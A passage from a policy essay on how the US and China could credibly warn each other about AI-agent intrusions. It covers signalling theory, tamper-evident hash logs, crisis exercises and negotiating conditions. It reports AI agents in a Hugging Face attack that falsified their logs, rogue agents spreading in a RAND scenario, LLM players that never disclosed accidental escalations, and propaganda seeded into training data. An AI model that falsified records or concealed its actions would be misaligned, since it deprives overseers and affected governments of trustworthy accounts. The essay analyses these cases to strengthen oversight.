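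*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two kinds of cost, those the sender will pay in future instalments and those it pays now but can later recover by keeping its word. For example, a developer might deposit money with a third party and get it back after handing over the promised logs. In Quek's experiments, recoverable costs improved credibility even when they were low, while the other three kinds helped only when they were high, so a low-cost gesture of regret may achieve nothing.

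Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) disputes part of Fearon's result. In his model, bluffing is possible because mobilising an army improves the chance of winning as well as costing money. An offer to send American engineers into the Chengdu hospital has the same defect, because it is expensive but would also give an attacker better access. Beijing could more safely accept advice that its own staff can act on, such as a list of machines to disconnect and stolen passwords to cancel.

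Such help is good evidence of an accident, because an attacker who gave it would be ending its own attack. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If Washington would send a working list in 80 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of attacks, receiving one raises the odds of an accident to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the message also arrives before the hospital has noticed anything, and this is four times as likely after an accident as after an attack, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if Beijing initially thought an accident only 10 per cent likely, perhaps during a dispute over Taiwan, the same evidence would raise that to only 64 per cent. The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, and these probabilities are also invented.

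A quick message is weaker evidence of good faith once the victim has found the intruder, because admitting responsibility then concedes little. A late message does not prove guilt either. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack. Washington could say early that it is still investigating. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* notes that officials could use such a line to say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

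A record of accurate messages also helps, though it is easy to overvalue. Suppose an honest government's messages pass a later check 95 per cent of the time and a dishonest government's 70 per cent. Ten passes in a row multiply the odds of honesty by about 21, while one failure divides them by six, cancelling about six passes. But a dishonest government could report a dozen minor incidents truthfully and then lie about a serious one. Beijing should give more weight to past messages that embarrassed Washington than to those that did not harm its interests.

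### Ways to check a claim without exposing secrets

Economists distinguish evidence that a recipient can verify from assertion. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that a sender can withhold verifiable information but can't lie about it. In theory this puts pressure on the sender to disclose, since a recipient who knows that the evidence exists will take a refusal as a bad sign. That pressure weakens when the sender might have another reason for secrecy. Washington, for example, might refuse to release a test's instructions because they prove guilt, or because they reveal how an American company trains its models. The two governments could restore some of the pressure by agreeing in advance on a short list of evidence that each will always provide, because a refusal would then be harder to excuse.

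Tamper-evident logs could go on that list. A program computes a short code, called a hash, for each log entry from that entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the company sends its latest hash to an outside body every hour, it cannot rewrite earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the hashes it has already sent. If the company also arranges the hashes in a tree, it can reveal one entry out of a million and prove, with about 20 hashes, that the entry was in the original log. The other entries stay secret as long as each contains a random number, which keeps anyone from working out its contents by testing guesses against its hash.

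This method shows that nobody altered the record after the company lodged the hash. It can't show that the record was accurate or complete to begin with. Agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified logs, so a developer would have to record agents' actions on a machine the agents cannot reach. A government could also keep its real orders out of the record by giving them by telephone.

Limited technical evidence, such as two server addresses and the times of entry, lets the hospital check the message against its own records. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models messages that combine claims that are easy to fake with claims that are hard to fake. A match would show that Washington has inside knowledge of the intrusion, but an attacker would have that too. Evidence about purpose, such as the task the company gave the agent or signs that the agent broke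 into American networks in the same way, is more useful. The hardest deception to expose would be a real test that somebody had deliberately left insecure.

Technical records may also fail to reveal a state's involvement. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) includes a case in which a network linked to Russian military intelligence used more than 280 websites to seed the training data of AI models with propaganda. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors identified the operation, which the AI systems' own records had not revealed.

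Outside investigators can read sensitive records and publish only their conclusions. The Hugging Face investigation corrected OpenAI's account in this way, although it relied on data from OpenAI. Beijing might not trust a team made up only of Americans. A panel with one member from each country and a third whom both accept would be more convincing, but American agencies are unlikely to let it search their classified files. The panel could still conclude that the company's records are consistent with an accident, but that would not prove that no official was involved.

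| Means | What it can support | What it cannot prove | Main secret at risk | When it is useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed the record later | That the record is true and complete | The entries the company reveals | First hours, if already set up |
| Addresses and times | The sender knows about this intrusion | That it was an accident | What the sender can see | First hours |
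| Test instructions | The agent had another task | That no other orders existed | How the company tests its models | First days |
| Working containment steps | The sender is willing to end the intrusion | That nobody intended it | The weakness the agent used | First hours |
| Outside investigators | The company's account fits its records | That no government agency was involved | Whatever the investigators see | Weeks later |

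On the first night, most of the evidence Beijing can use is about whether Washington is behaving as an innocent party would. Evidence about what happened comes later, but officials who expect investigators to read the logs have a reason not to lie in the first message.

### Crisis exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant exercise, a two-hour scenario that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times in 2025 with 50 participants. The participants, about a third of them current or former officials, played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out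 the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and acted to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive options. This is evidence that a believable message could change whether a government chooses confrontation or cooperation. But in the second turn the organisers told the players what had happened, so the exercise did not test whether the players would have believed the same explanation from Beijing.

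*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that tested the stage before a government sends a warning. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. The ministers had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account. A government in that position might pass on a false account in good faith. Acting against the company also meant admitting the government's own mistake. The players discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries.

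In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player was told it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 games. No model told its opponent that the action was an accident, and the opponents treated the accidents as aggression. Models are a poor substitute for officials, and these models never chose to back down, even under acute pressure. Still, the result is a reason for the notification form to require an explanation, especially if officials use AI to draft or interpret messages.

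The Institute for Security and Technology ran a simulation that bears more directly on whether a warning will be believed. In *Responding to the Unknown*, participants faced ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference.

No known public exercise has measured whether officials can tell an honest accident report from a false one. Organisers could test this by giving several groups the same intrusion and the same message, making the message true for only half of them, and varying the evidence attached to it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) already varies intent in its cyberattack scenarios, but not in its loss-of-control scenarios. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* recommends including costly signals in exercises with both competitors and allies. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has suggested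 joint or parallel US–China exercises on AI risks.

### Objections to the channel

One objection is that the channel rewards concealment, because a government that admits an incident gets blamed, while one that stays silent may escape notice. The channel alone can't fix this, but the two governments can reduce the problem by agreeing that a prompt warning will count in the sender's favour, and that hiding a known incident will count against the government that hid it, even if the incident was an accident. The sender would still owe repairs and compensation, so an attacker would gain less by falsely claiming that an attack was an accident.

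A channel could also leak intelligence. A government that sends a warning reveals a weakness, and one that asks "is this yours?" reveals what its defenders have noticed. But the recipient of a warning already has traces of the agent on its own network. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Global Times that cooperation need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Some leakage is unavoidable, and for a minor incident the harm may outweigh the benefit of sending a message.

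Either government might close the channel during a dispute to gain leverage, or demand trade concessions to keep it open. The risk is greater because the same officials negotiate trade and AI. Beijing has cancelled military talks for political reasons. A public promise to keep accepting warnings during disputes would make closing it more embarrassing, though leaders often avoid promises that limit their options.

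A warning could falsely reassure its recipient. Officials might leave a network connected because Washington has called the intrusion an accident, even though an accidental intrusion can do as much damage to patient records as a deliberate one. Players in the exercises by Smith and colleagues identified measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Beijing should take a warning into account when deciding how to treat Washington, but should never delay protecting the hospital because of it.

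### Chinese conditions and American doubts

Critics in both countries can argue that the channel serves the other side more. American companies have disclosed most of the known incidents, so the United States might send most of the warnings and China might gain most of the information. But China might be judged by definitions and tests that Americans wrote.

In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out three conditions for cooperation, which AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises. The first is reciprocity, including mutual exchange on incident reporting and model evaluation methods. She says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. The second is that cooperation should be limited to serious risks, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, and that security should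 not become a pretext for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. The third is that AI should not be governed by a closed group of countries that leaves out developing ones.

If Washington graded incidents with CAISI's classified tests, Beijing could reasonably object that it was accepting an American verdict it could not check. Reporting server addresses and times of entry avoids that problem, because either side can check them against its own records. A shared vocabulary matters for the same reason. Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words for very different degrees of machine autonomy. The Chinese foreign ministry describes the dialogue as resting on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

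American doubts are mostly about competition. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET thought the most realistic goal for now was a conversation about how each country sees those risks. There is similar concern in China that calls to slow AI development could hold back Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

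Both sets of concerns favour a narrow channel. Xiao called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and preferred specific areas where the risks are clearly shared, including communication about incidents. Reciprocity is harder to arrange, because the two countries will not have the same number of incidents. Equal duties would be fairer than equal numbers of messages. Each government would use the same trigger for sending a warning, provide the same kinds of evidence and answer questions within the same time. If the United States then sent ten warnings and China sent two, American officials could not tell from those numbers whether China had fewer incidents or was hiding some, but they could ask about particular intrusions.
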